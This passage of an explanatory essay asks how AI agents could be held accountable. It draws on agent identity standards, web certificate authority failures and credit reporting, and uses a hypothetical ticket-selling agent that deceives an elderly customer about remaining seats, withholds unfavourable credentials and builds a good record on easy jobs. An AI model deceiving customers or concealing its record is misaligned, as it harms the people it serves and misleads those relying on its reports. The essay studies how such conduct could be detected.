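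Another individual draft, *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), distinguishes evidence from a signed claim, which is only as reliable as the signer. For B, evidence would be a fingerprint of each conversation, made at the time and linked to the previous fingerprint, so that nobody could later rewrite the conversation unnoticed. This record would preserve B's claim about the last seat but would not show that it was false.

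Sharif also proposes five trust levels, from unsigned to fully audited. They measure how sure an issuer is of an agent's identity, so an agent at the highest level could still cheat its customers. Most of the field is far below that level. In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that provide tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard, and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity check.

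At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, two working groups and a session on tracing delegation discussed how to identify agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on the meeting and argues that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. Flanagan also worries about the privacy of the people behind the agents, since a flight search could reveal a traveller's medical condition, or a job interview that the traveller wants to hide from an employer. A record of how agents treat people would also expose private details, such as the elderly woman's operation in the complaint about B.

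The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Courtney and colleagues note that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments in early 2026 on how to secure agent systems. A request about security more naturally covers attacks on an agent than attacks by an agent on its customers.

### One encounter, step by step

Suppose A wants to book the £188 seat, and B has an Agent Card, an ANS registration and a credential of the kind Xu and colleagues propose. A first looks up B's domain, then downloads the card and follows the domain's records to the log entry for version 4 of B.

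Next, A has to confirm that it is talking to the real B. B's certificate is public, so an impostor could send a copy. A therefore requires B to sign something new with its private key. In the scheme of Xu and colleagues, A sends a single-use random number, and B signs a package containing that number and its credentials. An impostor could not reuse a recorded answer from B to another agent, because it would contain the wrong number. ANS checks B's signature while setting up the encrypted connection, and A then compares the fingerprint of B's certificate with the one in the log.

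A now checks that each credential comes from an issuer on A's list of trusted issuers, has a valid signature, was issued to B, and has not expired.

An issuer can also withdraw a certificate before it expires, for example after a thief copies the private key. A checks the issuer's list of withdrawn certificates, which under the ANS draft should show a withdrawal within five minutes. A also confirms that the latest log entry still lists B as active. The registrar revokes a registration when the owner retires the agent, loses the domain or hands it to a new operator. Deceiving a customer is not one of these reasons, so B's registration remains active.

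Xu and colleagues add a test of whether B is working properly at that moment. A might ask B to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash, all within a time limit. Once B has done this, A has to make its decision.

B has passed every check, and A has not seen the elderly woman's complaint. A would also have to search a reputation record to find it, and would need instructions from its owner on what to do with the result.

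### An example credential

The credential that Xu and colleagues print as an example has these main fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Agent capability credential | Shows what sort of claim it makes |
| Subject | The agent's identifier | Lets A check that the credential belongs to B |
| Rating system | AgentBench, version 0.2.1 | Names the test |
| Rating | 0.785 out of 1.000 | Gives the overall result |
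| Scores by area | Planning 0.82; web-shop tool use 0.75; operating system 0.68; lateral thinking 0.89 | Shows strengths and weaknesses |
| Report | A link | Leads to the full results |
| Dataset hash | A fingerprint | Identifies the data used in the test |

A complete credential also includes its issuer's name and signature. AgentBench is a public test of how well language models carry out tasks, such as finding a product that fits a description in a simulated online shop. The overall rating is the plain average of the four scores. A buyer might reasonably want to see all of them, but none measures whether the agent deceives people, and B could hold this exact credential.

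The issuer checks the owner's claims. It has the agent write a text and looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the underlying language model. It also tests each tool the agent lists, then runs the benchmark. Issuers could put a similar amount of work into testing how an agent treats customers.

Besides origin and capabilities, the credentials that Xu and colleagues propose can cover compliance with regulations, which a suitably qualified issuer would have to confirm. Their example is an agent that handles personal data and must follow data protection rules. A credential for that would be some evidence of how the agent treats people, at least with regard to their privacy.

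### What a good record earns

Each hiring party still sets its own threshold for trust. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent's authority should grow with its record. A's owner might start by limiting a new seller to bookings under £200 and having a person approve each one. After 500 successful bookings, the owner might raise the limit to £10,000 and drop the approval. (The figures are invented.)

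Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs. They suggest separate credentials for separate kinds of work, so that booking thousands of short flights would not qualify B to sell a cruise. But if the cruise record covers only completed bookings, B could earn a good one while cheating elderly customers, and the scheme would then give B larger sums to handle and less human supervision.

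The same scheme could punish B severely if the record included its treatment of customers. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a sudden fall in an agent's reputation should immediately cancel its current permissions. In the earlier invented example, each case that reached the record had to cost B more than £320. If B makes 100 bookings a day and earns £8 on each, a suspension by all its trading partners would cost it £800 a day. A false complaint could do as much damage to an honest seller.

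### Where a record of treatment could go

| System and status | What it proves | Who vouches | Treatment of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A Agent Card (version 1.0 in use) | What the operator says the agent can do | The operator | No field |
| Agent Name Service (drafts, working software) | Control of a domain and the declared version | Registrar and log operator | None in the registration; can link to outside audits |
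| LEI and vLEI (in use) | Which legal entity is involved | GLEIF and its approved issuers | None |
| ERC-8004 (two of three registries running by May 2026) | Who owns the agent's token and what reviewers posted | Blockchain for the entries; reviewers for their content | Possible through free tags |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent (FIDO standards in development) | That a user authorised a purchase | The user | Consent to pay only |
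| AgentDID credential (research prototype) | Benchmark scores, origin, compliance | Issuers the verifier trusts | Possible under compliance, such as data protection |

None of these systems defines a general field for how an agent treats people, though several have an obvious place for one. A2A allows extensions to the Agent Card. An ANS agent can publish a second document, the Trust Card, listing outside certificates. Courtney and colleagues mention certificates of compliance with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records, which already cover one way of treating people well. Courtney and colleagues leave for future work the standard types of claim and the approval of issuers to make them. Developers in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum have also discussed an incident registry, in which reports would involve a deposit and could be challenged and go to arbitration. The registry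 could hold the elderly woman's complaint if its rules counted harm to customers as an incident.

Adding a field to the example credential would require only a different test in place of AgentBench and an issuer competent to run it. But B stores its own credentials and chooses which ones to show, so it would withhold an unfavourable one. Complaints therefore belong in a record that B does not control.

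Credentials could still work if A insisted on seeing a favourable one. Suppose an ombudsman issued one-month certificates to ticket agencies with no unresolved complaints about misleading customers. The ticket agency's certificate would lapse soon after the ombudsman upheld the elderly woman's complaint, and A could turn B away for not having one. But until most agencies had a certificate, A would probably have to turn C away too.

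## What does the web's certificate system show?

Browser makers once had the problem that A would have with the ombudsman's certificates. They wanted to steer people away from websites without a certificate, but in 2015 most of the pages people visited had none. Within about five years most did, and browsers had also stopped accepting certificates from several of the companies that issue them, including one of the largest. Few other systems have made so many strangers follow a rule by having software turn away those who break it. However, the rule only covers who a website is, not how it treats its visitors.

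### How a browser recognises a website

Suppose the traveller visits the airline's website from a hotel. Whoever runs the hotel's network could send back a copy of the site and collect the traveller's card number. To prevent this, the real site proves that it holds a private key, and it supplies a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to the airline's domain.

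A certificate authority is an organisation that signs these statements. The airline sends the authority its public key, and the authority replies with a random value to place at an agreed address on the site. If the value appears there, the authority concludes that the applicant controls the domain, and it signs the statement. Software can do all of this in seconds, and the authority doesn't need to learn who runs the site.

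The browser then traces the site's certificate back to the authority. The certificate is signed with an intermediate key, which the authority uses for everyday work. The intermediate key has its own certificate, and the chain of signatures leads back to the authority's root key, which it keeps offline. The browser accepts the site if every signature is valid, no certificate has expired, and the root is on a list that comes with the browser or the operating system. Google, Mozilla (which makes Firefox), Apple and Microsoft each decide which roots go on their own lists. Engineers call this system the web public key infrastructure.

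In general, any certificate authority that browsers accept can sign for any domain. A small authority can vouch for a foreign bank that has never heard of it, so every site's security depends on the most careless authority that browsers accept.

### Valid certificates for phishing sites

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, gives free certificates to anyone who passes the domain check. People asked how it would keep certificates from phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. Its director answered in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (Aas, 2015) that certificate authorities were the wrong organizations to do this.

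A certificate authority sees very little of a site's content, and the content can change long before the certificate expires. Google and Microsoft crawl the whole web and can warn people inside the browser, whereas an authority that refuses a certificate only removes the padlock icon. Phishers can also apply to whichever authority is least careful. Aas also worried about mistakes, because if every website needs a certificate to function, an authority that wrongly refuses one shuts down a business or silences a speaker.

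As a concession to people who disliked this, Let's Encrypt checked applicants against Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites, until January 2019.

Phishers got certificates from Let's Encrypt. *In the span of a year, Let's Encrypt managed to make people* (Vatu, 2017) reports that Vincent Lynch, who worked for a certificate reseller, found 15,270 Let's Encrypt certificates containing the word "PayPal" from about a year. Lynch estimated from a sample of 1,000 domains that 96.7% of them had gone to phishing sites, according to Slashdot's *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites*. Sophos News (2017) discussed a projection of 35,000 "PayPal" certificates by the end of that year. As far as anyone knows, every certificate correctly linked a key to a domain, even when the domain belonged to a phisher.

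Several people in the security industry wanted certificate authorities to do more. *Malvertising campaign used a free certificate from Let's Encrypt* (2016) reports that criminals had used a certificate to disguise their traffic, and that a researcher at Trend Micro, a security company, disagreed with the policy of leaving such certificates in place. Slashdot's *Let's Encrypt Criticized Over Speedy HTTPS Certifications* quotes Justin Jett of Plixer, a network analytics firm, who wanted some vetting of applicants. The PKI Consortium (2019), a trade group for the certificate industry, instead blamed browser designers. It argued that the padlock only ever meant that the connection was encrypted, and that browsers should have displayed identity separately.

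Lynch's count partly supports both sides. Authorities other than Let's Encrypt had together issued 461 "PayPal" certificates that phishers later used. These authorities mostly charged money, and phishers also knew that they would refuse a name like "PayPal". So a crude check probably deterred criminals where an authority applied it. But the criminals went to Let's Encrypt instead, and Aas had predicted that they would find some authority to use. Even if every authority had refused the word, a phisher could still have used an address that didn't contain it.

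The web ended up with certificates for identity and separate lists, such as Safe Browsing, that cover some conduct. Agent Name Service registrations rely on the same domain checks as certificates, so they don't cover conduct either.

### The company name that people ignored

Authorities also sold a more expensive certificate, called extended validation (EV). Before issuing one, the authority checked that a legally registered company ran the site, and browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address. A phishing site would normally have no name there, so customers who looked for it would have been safer.

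*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether customers looked at the company name shown in the browser. The researchers worked on Google's Chrome, so they could run the experiment on ordinary people during normal browsing. The control group saw the name as usual, and the treatment group visited the same kinds of site without it. If people relied on the name, some of those who lost it should have become more cautious, for instance by leaving the page or not filling in a form, but most measures of behaviour did not change.

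The experiment was many orders of magnitude larger than any earlier study of EV. Its subjects were visiting genuine sites, so it didn't directly test whether the name protects people from fake ones. But a customer who doesn't notice that the name has disappeared from a real bank's site is unlikely to notice that it's missing from a fake one. Researchers who tested an early version of the display in Internet Explorer 7 also found that people without training overlooked it.

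Chrome and Firefox both moved the website owner's verified name out of the address bar in 2019. In *Intent to Ship*, Thayer (2019) forwarded Mozilla's plan to keep the name in a panel that users could open.

Certificate sellers objected. Callan (2019), who worked for the EV certificate seller Sectigo, called EV a highly effective protection for consumers in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them*. In Sectigo's podcast *Root Causes 32* (2019), he cited university research which found that sites with EV certificates were much less likely to host phishing or malware. That is compatible with the Chrome experiment, because criminals may well avoid a certificate that requires company papers even if customers never look for it.

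The name could also mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it. Some browsers then displayed the same name for his site as for the payments company Stripe.

Unlike people, software agents read every field their owners tell them to read. A could check the company behind each seller against a list of upheld complaints before every booking. If EV sites are more honest, A could also take that into account, which human shoppers did not do. Its owner would still have to tell it to do so, and accept that fares might be higher.

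### How browser makers discipline authorities

Browser makers have been much stricter with certificate authorities than authorities have been with websites. Browser makers changed their methods because of a case that began in the summer of 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and withdrew the false certificates it knew about, but did not tell the browser makers.

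In late August an Iranian Gmail user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome happened to carry a list of the keys that Google's sites used, so it rejected a false certificate that other browsers accepted. By then the certificate had exposed the traffic of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The main browser makers started removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate issuers within about a day of the report, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

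Google had discovered the forgery by luck, and most domain owners had no way to discover one. Its engineers therefore designed Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs like the one the Agent Name Service later adopted. Before using a new certificate, a site obtains signed timestamps from several logs, which commit the logs' operators to publishing the certificate. Chrome has required these timestamps for all new certificates since 2018. A forger trying to fool Chrome now has to put the forgery on public record, where the domain's owner can find it.

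The logs proved useful again in autumn 2026, when attackers took over the registries for web addresses ending in .gh, .sl and .as (Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa). This let them pass the domain check and obtain valid certificates for several Google domains. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) finds no fault with the authorities that issued the certificates. Google blocked the certificates in Chrome, then used the logs to identify other organisations the attackers had targeted. The total in CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* comes from an examination of the logs.

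The logs also exposed problems at Symantec, one of the largest authorities. In 2015 Google found certificates for its own domain that Symantec staff had made as a test. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more unauthorised certificates in the logs. An investigation then showed that Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates with little supervision, and Google estimated that at least 30,000 were in doubt. In March Google proposed phasing Symantec out, and later that year Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Chrome didn't reject the last of the old certificates until October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's report, because so many websites depended on Symantec that a sudden removal would have broken much of the web.

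In 2024 Entrust lost its place among the certificate issuers that Chrome accepts, mainly because it was slow to correct its mistakes. It had issued about 26,000 EV certificates that lacked a required link to its policies. Industry rules required it to revoke them within five days, but it delayed. In June Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that November, citing years of similar failures. Sectigo then took over Entrust's website certificate business.

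On 30 May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued after 31 July by two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), Google accused them of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, but did not allege that anyone had been attacked. Certificates issued before the deadline continued to work until they expired, which penalized the authorities while giving their customers time to switch. Chrome takes the issue date from the logs' timestamps because an authority could backdate the certificate itself. Mozilla found in 2016 that WoSign, a Chinese authority, had done this.

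A certificate authority can also be penalized for a technical breach. In June 2026, Chrome began requiring that a root used for websites serve no other purpose. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, had seven intermediate certificates that broke the rule. According to its incident report, by clopez (2026), in *Firmaprofesional*, none of the seven had ever issued a certificate for a website. Google notified the company on 10 July and set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional had twice confirmed that it had read the policy and would comply, and it accepted the penalty without asking for an exemption.

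Google can also change the rules for authorities that have done nothing wrong. DigiCert has told its customers that, from September 2027, Chrome will accept at most two active roots from each authority. DigiCert is moving its new certificates to meet this limit.

### A private key of 4

The most dangerous recent failure was at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. A private key of the type it used is normally a number of up to 116 digits. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that lists the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediates as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Anyone can compute a public key from its private key, so an attacker only had to try small numbers until one produced the public key in eMudhra's certificate. *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026) reports that this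 took less than a second. With the keys for website certificates, the attacker could sign a certificate for any website.

A researcher called Wayne reported the problem on Saturday 17 October 2026. As proof, Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here" with all eight keys, and anyone could check the signatures against eMudhra's certificates. Mozilla's Jackson writes in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that the report reached Mozilla at 20:06 UTC and that Firefox was blocking the certificates by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day. Its users did not have to restart the browser, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Apple followed on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. By the 22nd, eMudhra had decided to leave the business.

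Discovering the problem took far longer. A public notice about the incident, also titled *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), says that anyone could have worked out the keys since eMudhra created the certificates in April 2025. They were public for about 18 months. Ben Cartwright-Cox, who runs the internet monitoring service BGP.tools, called it "bonkers that no one noticed". A public record helps catch a breach only if somebody runs the right check.

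The notice also states that the logs contain no entries for the eight intermediates from the period in question, which indicates that nobody could have used the keys against browsers that require logging. Much other software does not require logging. According to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), some command-line tools on Apple's computers could still accept the bad certificates until an update on 9 November. AI agents often connect through tools like these rather than a browser, so the quick block would not have protected some of them.

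Google then asked eMudhra how it had made and stored the keys of its other root, although nobody had shown those keys to be weak. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that the company's answers had not shown that the danger was confined to the eight known keys, and that Chrome would reject new certificates under that root after 16 November. So an authority can lose its place for failing to prove that it is safe. eMudhra later admitted that eight further keys had passed through the memory of an ordinary program, outside the hardware meant to protect them.

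Some of the harm fell on innocent parties. Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) records users telling Mozilla that two Indian government websites would no longer load. A certificate service for American universities had to ask its members to replace their certificates by the November deadline.

### How most websites came to have certificates

In 2015, browser makers could not block every site without a certificate, because people would have switched to a browser that still opened those sites. Instead, they increased the pressure on sites gradually. In January 2017, Chrome began to label pages "Not secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers over an unencrypted connection. In July 2018, it extended the label to every page without HTTPS, the encrypted connection that a certificate makes possible.

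At the end of 2015, about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded came over HTTPS. Let's Encrypt, using Firefox's data, put the share at 58% in mid-2017 and 81% in early 2020. The warnings were probably one cause among several, since certificates had also become free and automatic, and Google's search engine had given encrypted sites a small advantage since 2014.

As encryption became normal, Chrome made the sign of an encrypted page less prominent. In slides presented with their study, Thompson and colleagues show the word "Secure" beside the address in an older version, only a padlock in the next, and eventually nothing. They compare this to a car, which shows an engine light only when the engine needs checking.

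The ombudsman's certificate could spread in the same way. At first, A might accept sellers without a certificate but tell the traveller that they lack one. Later, A might require one for expensive bookings, and reject all sellers without one only when most agencies had joined. But the web's certificates spread because a computer could issue one in seconds for almost nothing. An ombudsman has to read complaints, which takes staff and money, and small agencies might not be able to afford the fee.

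### Could harm to people count as a breach?

Browser makers could act against eMudhra within hours because the signatures were proof in themselves, so they didn't have to trust Wayne. The case against Entrust took longer to judge, but the faulty certificates and missed deadlines were on public record. Someone with similar power over agents could just as quickly enforce a rule about how agents treat humans, provided that a breach left evidence of this kind.

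The elderly woman currently has no such evidence, because her conversation with B was private and the airline doesn't publish how many seats it has left.

This would change if B had to sign its messages to customers and the airline signed an hourly count of its unsold seats. The woman could then produce B's statement from 2:05 that one seat remained, and the airline's count of forty from 2:00. A program could confirm that the two conflict without relying on her word. B might reply that it meant one seat at that price, so the airline would have to count each fare separately. She could keep the conversation private unless she chose to complain, and a public log would need to hold only its fingerprint.

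The same method would work for norms that are already easy to check, such as AI disclosure and refunds. But no second record would contradict B if it had frightened the woman using only true statements. B would also have no reason to sign anything showing that it had kept her medical details.

Blocking phishing sites is the closest the web has come to policing harm to people, and it works partly because a crawler can usually inspect a phishing page. Google's crawler, for example, can detect a copy of PayPal's login form at an address that doesn't belong to PayPal. B can say something different to each customer, so its honesty with a crawler would be little evidence of how it treats an anxious woman waiting for surgery.

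Gatekeepers also tend to enforce the rules they can check. Chrome stopped trusting Firmaprofesional over seven certificates that had never been used to identify a website, but continued to trust Let's Encrypt after it had issued thousands of certificates to thieves. Both decisions made sense under the rules. An agent market run the same way could easily be strict about a missing AI disclosure and do nothing about an agent that bullies people with true statements.

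The web's method may be better suited to disciplining whoever certifies the agents. Browser makers judged a relatively small number of certificate authorities, rather than millions of websites, and expected those authorities to answer questions in public. If the ombudsman had to publish every certificate and every upheld complaint in the same log, anyone could see that it had certified the ticket agency while a complaint was still open. A's developer could then stop accepting the ombudsman's certificates, as Chrome did with Entrust's. The ombudsman could still avoid detection by never upholding a complaint, which no log would reveal.

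## What do credit records show?

Unlike web certificates, which cover who runs a website, credit files cover conduct. A company called a credit bureau compiles each file from many lenders' reports of what someone has borrowed and whether they repaid it. A bank that has never met an applicant can refuse a loan because the applicant failed to repay another lender. American files also cover unpaid child support, which has nothing to do with lenders. That makes them a close precedent for a record that would show A how B treated the elderly woman.

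### Merchants who consulted a judge

Merchants needed such records long before credit bureaus existed. At the fairs of Champagne in the 12th and 13th centuries, a merchant could show a good sample of cloth, deliver worse cloth later and never return. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) modelled how a judge with no police could keep merchants honest.

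In their model, no two traders meet twice. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. A trader who is then cheated can appeal only if they consulted the judge beforehand. The judge orders the cheat to pay damages. The cheat can refuse, but the refusal stays on the record permanently.

In the paper's most demanding example, an honest deal earns each side £100, or £67 after paying £33 to consult the judge. Cheating earns £700, which is £600 more than honesty, so the judge makes an order that costs the cheat £600. A cheat who refuses to pay loses all later deals. If a trader values each deal at 90% of the one before, those later deals are together worth nine times £67, or about £600, which is just enough to make paying worthwhile. A merchant who traded less often would do better to keep the money and leave.

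An innocent trader also has a selfish reason to avoid the cheat. A merchant with an unpaid judgment has no standing left to lose, so he will cheat his next partner and ignore the next judgment too. The rule about appeals gives traders a reason to look up the record, because anyone who doesn't cannot appeal and is an easy target. Milgrom and colleagues also describe a version without a judge, in which everyone knows everyone's record and a trader who fails to punish a cheat is punished next. This resembles stern judging in the donation game.

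The version with a judge could give A a reason to care about the elderly woman. Suppose she could take her £310 claim to the same judge that travel agents use. If B refused to pay, it would have nothing more to lose by cheating A, so A should avoid B. If B paid, she would have her money back and A could safely book the cheaper seat. But the judge in the model hears only from people who consulted him before the deal, and few airline passengers would think to do that.

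### Reputation with or without courts

Historians disagree about whether medieval trade worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs.

Edwards and Ogilvie also dispute the famous case of the Maghribi traders. These were Jewish merchants of the 11th century who did business around the Mediterranean and hired one another as agents in distant ports. The economist Avner Greif argued from their surviving letters that they kept agents honest, with little help from courts, by collectively refusing to hire anyone who had cheated one of them. Edwards and Ogilvie reply in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of the cases cited shows such a coalition, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with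 their agents. They accept that a circle of trusted associates helped some of the traders. Greif defended his account in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), arguing that the law played only a marginal role in long-distance trade.

If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the case fits Salib's view that reputation builds on law. If Greif is right, reputation can work largely without law, but the boycott he describes protected only members of the group, and the elderly woman is an outsider to booking agents.

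### Lending with shared files

There is better evidence on credit bureaus, because economists can compare countries that have them with countries that don't. For *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, published in a journal in 2002, Jappelli and Pagano (2000) collected data from credit bureaus and central banks. Across 40 countries, bank lending was about twice as large relative to GDP where lenders shared information. The gap was still more than 20 percentage points of GDP after they controlled for growth, law enforcement and creditors' rights. International bankers also rated these countries as less risky, and the researchers estimate that this difference in ratings corresponds to a bad-loan rate about one percentage point lower, compared with an average of 4.7%. They caution that cause and effect could run the other way, since lenders have more reason to set up a bureau where lending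 is already high.

Djankov, McLiesh and Shleifer (2007), in *Private credit in 129 countries*, dealt with part of this problem by looking at 65 cases in which a country introduced a bureau or a public registry. Private credit averaged 7.6 percentage points of GDP more in the five years afterwards than in the five years before. Over three years the rise was about 4 points, which could easily have been chance. In comparisons across countries, shared files were associated with more credit in poorer countries but not clearly in richer ones, where creditors' legal rights mattered more. Files may therefore be most useful where going to court is unrealistic, as it often is for a £310 dispute even in a rich country.

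Shared files give borrowers a reason to repay, because a default with one lender damages their standing with all the others. Jappelli and Pagano point out that this effect weakens if the file also contains good news. A borrower every lender already knows to be sound has little to fear from one reported default. B's thousands of completed bookings would protect it in the same way, so a record meant to deter mistreatment of customers should show complaints separately instead of averaging them into one score.

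### Erasing bad marks

American credit bureaus must delete a bankruptcy from a person's file after ten years. Because the timing doesn't depend on the person's recent behavior, a sudden change in credit at that point must come from the missing information. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) compared people whose bankruptcy had just been deleted with people whose bankruptcy was still on file. After the deletion, people who already had the best scores overtook an average of 19% of the population in credit score and gained about $1,800 in card limits. The gain in score disappeared within a year. These borrowers later fell behind on payments more often than their old scores had predicted, so even a ten-year-old bankruptcy had evidently been useful to lenders.

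The record of an old bankruptcy is less useful to employers, many of whom also look at credit reports. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* uses tax records to study the same kind of deletion. Credit limits rose considerably afterward, but employment and earnings did not change. The paper's explanation is that an old bankruptcy predicts trouble with credit but, once other basic facts about a person are known, does not help predict how they will do at work. A is in the employer's position if the elderly woman's complaint does not help predict whether B will deliver the ticket.

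Chile erased records on a much larger scale. In February 2012, a new law forced its bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about 21% of all adults, who each had less than roughly $5,000 in total defaults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, predicted each borrower's risk with and without the deleted records to see who would now look safer or riskier to a bank. They then compared both groups with people whose predicted risk had not changed. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among those who looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who looked riskier. Because the riskier-looking group was larger and borrowed more, total borrowing by the two groups fell by 3.5%.

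Most of the people hurt by the deletion in Chile had clean records. Poorer people who had borrowed little were hurt most, because banks could no longer distinguish them from defaulters. If the ticket agency could have the complaint about B erased, or replace B with a new agent that has no record, honest sellers like C would similarly bear part of the harm. The deletion's effect was also temporary, because new defaults still went on file, and within three years the registry listed almost as many people as before.

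### Overdue child support

Credit reports in the US can record wrongs against people who aren't lenders, such as a child and parent who are owed child support. Since 1984, Congress has required states to have procedures for reporting parents with large arrears to credit bureaus. The U.S. Code's *Information on overdue child support obligations* requires a bureau to include overdue support in its reports for up to seven years if a child support agency supplies the information.

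Reporting unpaid child support to credit bureaus looked promising at first. GAO's *Child Support Enforcement* (1990), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, describes a study in Marion County, Indiana. Over 11 months, the county collected an average of $1,208 from parents it had reported, 20% more than the $1,006 average from parents it had not. In Maine, more than 1,000 parents paid or made arrangements after the state warned that it was about to report them. A parent in Kentucky paid $1,800 in cash to avoid being reported. Officials in two agencies found the method particularly effective with self-employed parents, who have no employer to withhold support from their wages.

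None of this is strong evidence. The parents in Indiana may have differed in other ways, and GAO called the data sparse. A later report, also titled *Child Support Enforcement*, found that states still had not evaluated the effect on collections.

More recent figures are discouraging. The credit bureau TransUnion found that 66% of delinquent child support payments were still in arrears a year after the delinquency was reported (*Study Finds 66% of Delinquent Child Support Payments Remain in Arrears*). Auto Remarketing's *5 findings from TransUnion's analysis of child support payments & delinquency* adds that more than two-thirds of the parents opened a new credit account within 12 months of the report, so it did not cut most of them off from credit. Lenders may have learned little from it, since 68% of the parents already had low ("subprime") scores when the study began.

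Many parents in arrears may be short of money. *Implications of Consumer Debt for Families Served by Child Support* (Chanda, Cancian and Berger, 2025) covers 267,679 Wisconsin parents with support orders, including those who were up to date. On average over the period, 37% had debts in collection. Another bad mark on their credit records is not much of a threat to them. It should matter more to people with savings and a good score, like the parent in Kansas who paid $38,000 at once because of credit reporting. Parents who pay to avoid an entry don't appear in TransUnion's figures, so the figures can't measure how well the threat works.

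Lenders have a selfish reason to check credit records for overdue child support. A state can take the money out of a parent's wages or place a claim on the parent's house, which leaves less to repay the bank. The entry therefore helps the bank judge its own risk, even though the victim is a child with no connection to the bank.

Parents have reason to complain about how some states report child support debt. The Minnesota Department of Children, Youth, and Families treats a case with arrears as past due even if the parent is making payments, so someone who is steadily catching up can still look delinquent. A lower score might also keep a parent from getting a loan for a car they need to get to work, which would not help the child. The Arizona Legislature's *Consumer credit reports; use of child support or spousal maintenance obligation information* gives parents some protection by requiring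 the state to notify them before it reports a debt. They then have 15 days to request a review, and the state can't report the debt until the review is over.

### China's list of court defaulters

China applies a similar idea to court judgments. In 2013 its Supreme People's Court launched a public list of people and companies that evade judgments or refuse to comply when they are able to. The wronged party may be a bank, an unpaid worker or an injured pedestrian. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, or send their children to expensive private schools. The list contains no score, although foreign news reports often describe it as part of a single "social credit score".

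According to official figures, Chinese blacklists blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets in 2018, and by then about 3.5 million people and companies had met their obligations under pressure from the system. The figures don't show how many would have paid anyway. Chinese courts also became much better at finding and freezing bank accounts during those years, which would have increased payments even without the blacklists.

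Courts have also put people on the list who thought they had complied. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, could not buy a ticket home from a work trip because a court had blacklisted him. The court considered his apology in a defamation case insincere. The restriction on private schools also punishes children for what their parents did. Rules that took effect in 2017 limited most listings for evading a judgment to two years and let people apply for a correction. The court must consider the application within 15 days.

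The Chinese state requires airlines to reject passengers on the list, even though the airline loses a sale each time and the passenger would probably have been no trouble on board. Businesses can therefore be made to refuse profitable customers over harm to strangers. But this also gives the list's owner power over many parts of a person's life, and a mistake like the one Li alleged affects all of them.

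### Errors and disputes

In a study it sent to Congress in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. Of these, 26% found at least one error that might matter to a lender. After they disputed the errors, the credit bureaus changed the reports of 21% of the participants, and 13% saw a change in their score. For about 5%, the score improved enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

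Cooperation in the donation game could survive far more than 5% wrong verdicts, so errors on this scale should not remove the incentive to repay. But about 200 million Americans have credit files, and 5% of them is 10 million people.

Later data do not suggest that the problem has gone away. In 2024, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports asked more than 4,000 volunteers to check their credit reports, and 44% found an error. People who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, and nobody verified their answers, so this does not prove that errors have become more common. More than four in five complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that year were about credit reporting.

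American law lets people dispute any entry. If the bureau doesn't resolve the dispute, they can add a statement giving their side. Djankov and colleagues found more private credit in countries where borrowers have a legal right to inspect their data, though they don't claim that the right is the cause. A bureau usually passes a dispute on to the lender that supplied the entry and asks whether it is correct. That would be little use to B if C had invented a complaint, because the bureau would be asking C. In the FTC's 2015 follow-up, about 70% of the participants with unresolved disputes still believed that their reports contained errors.

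### When the rated company pays

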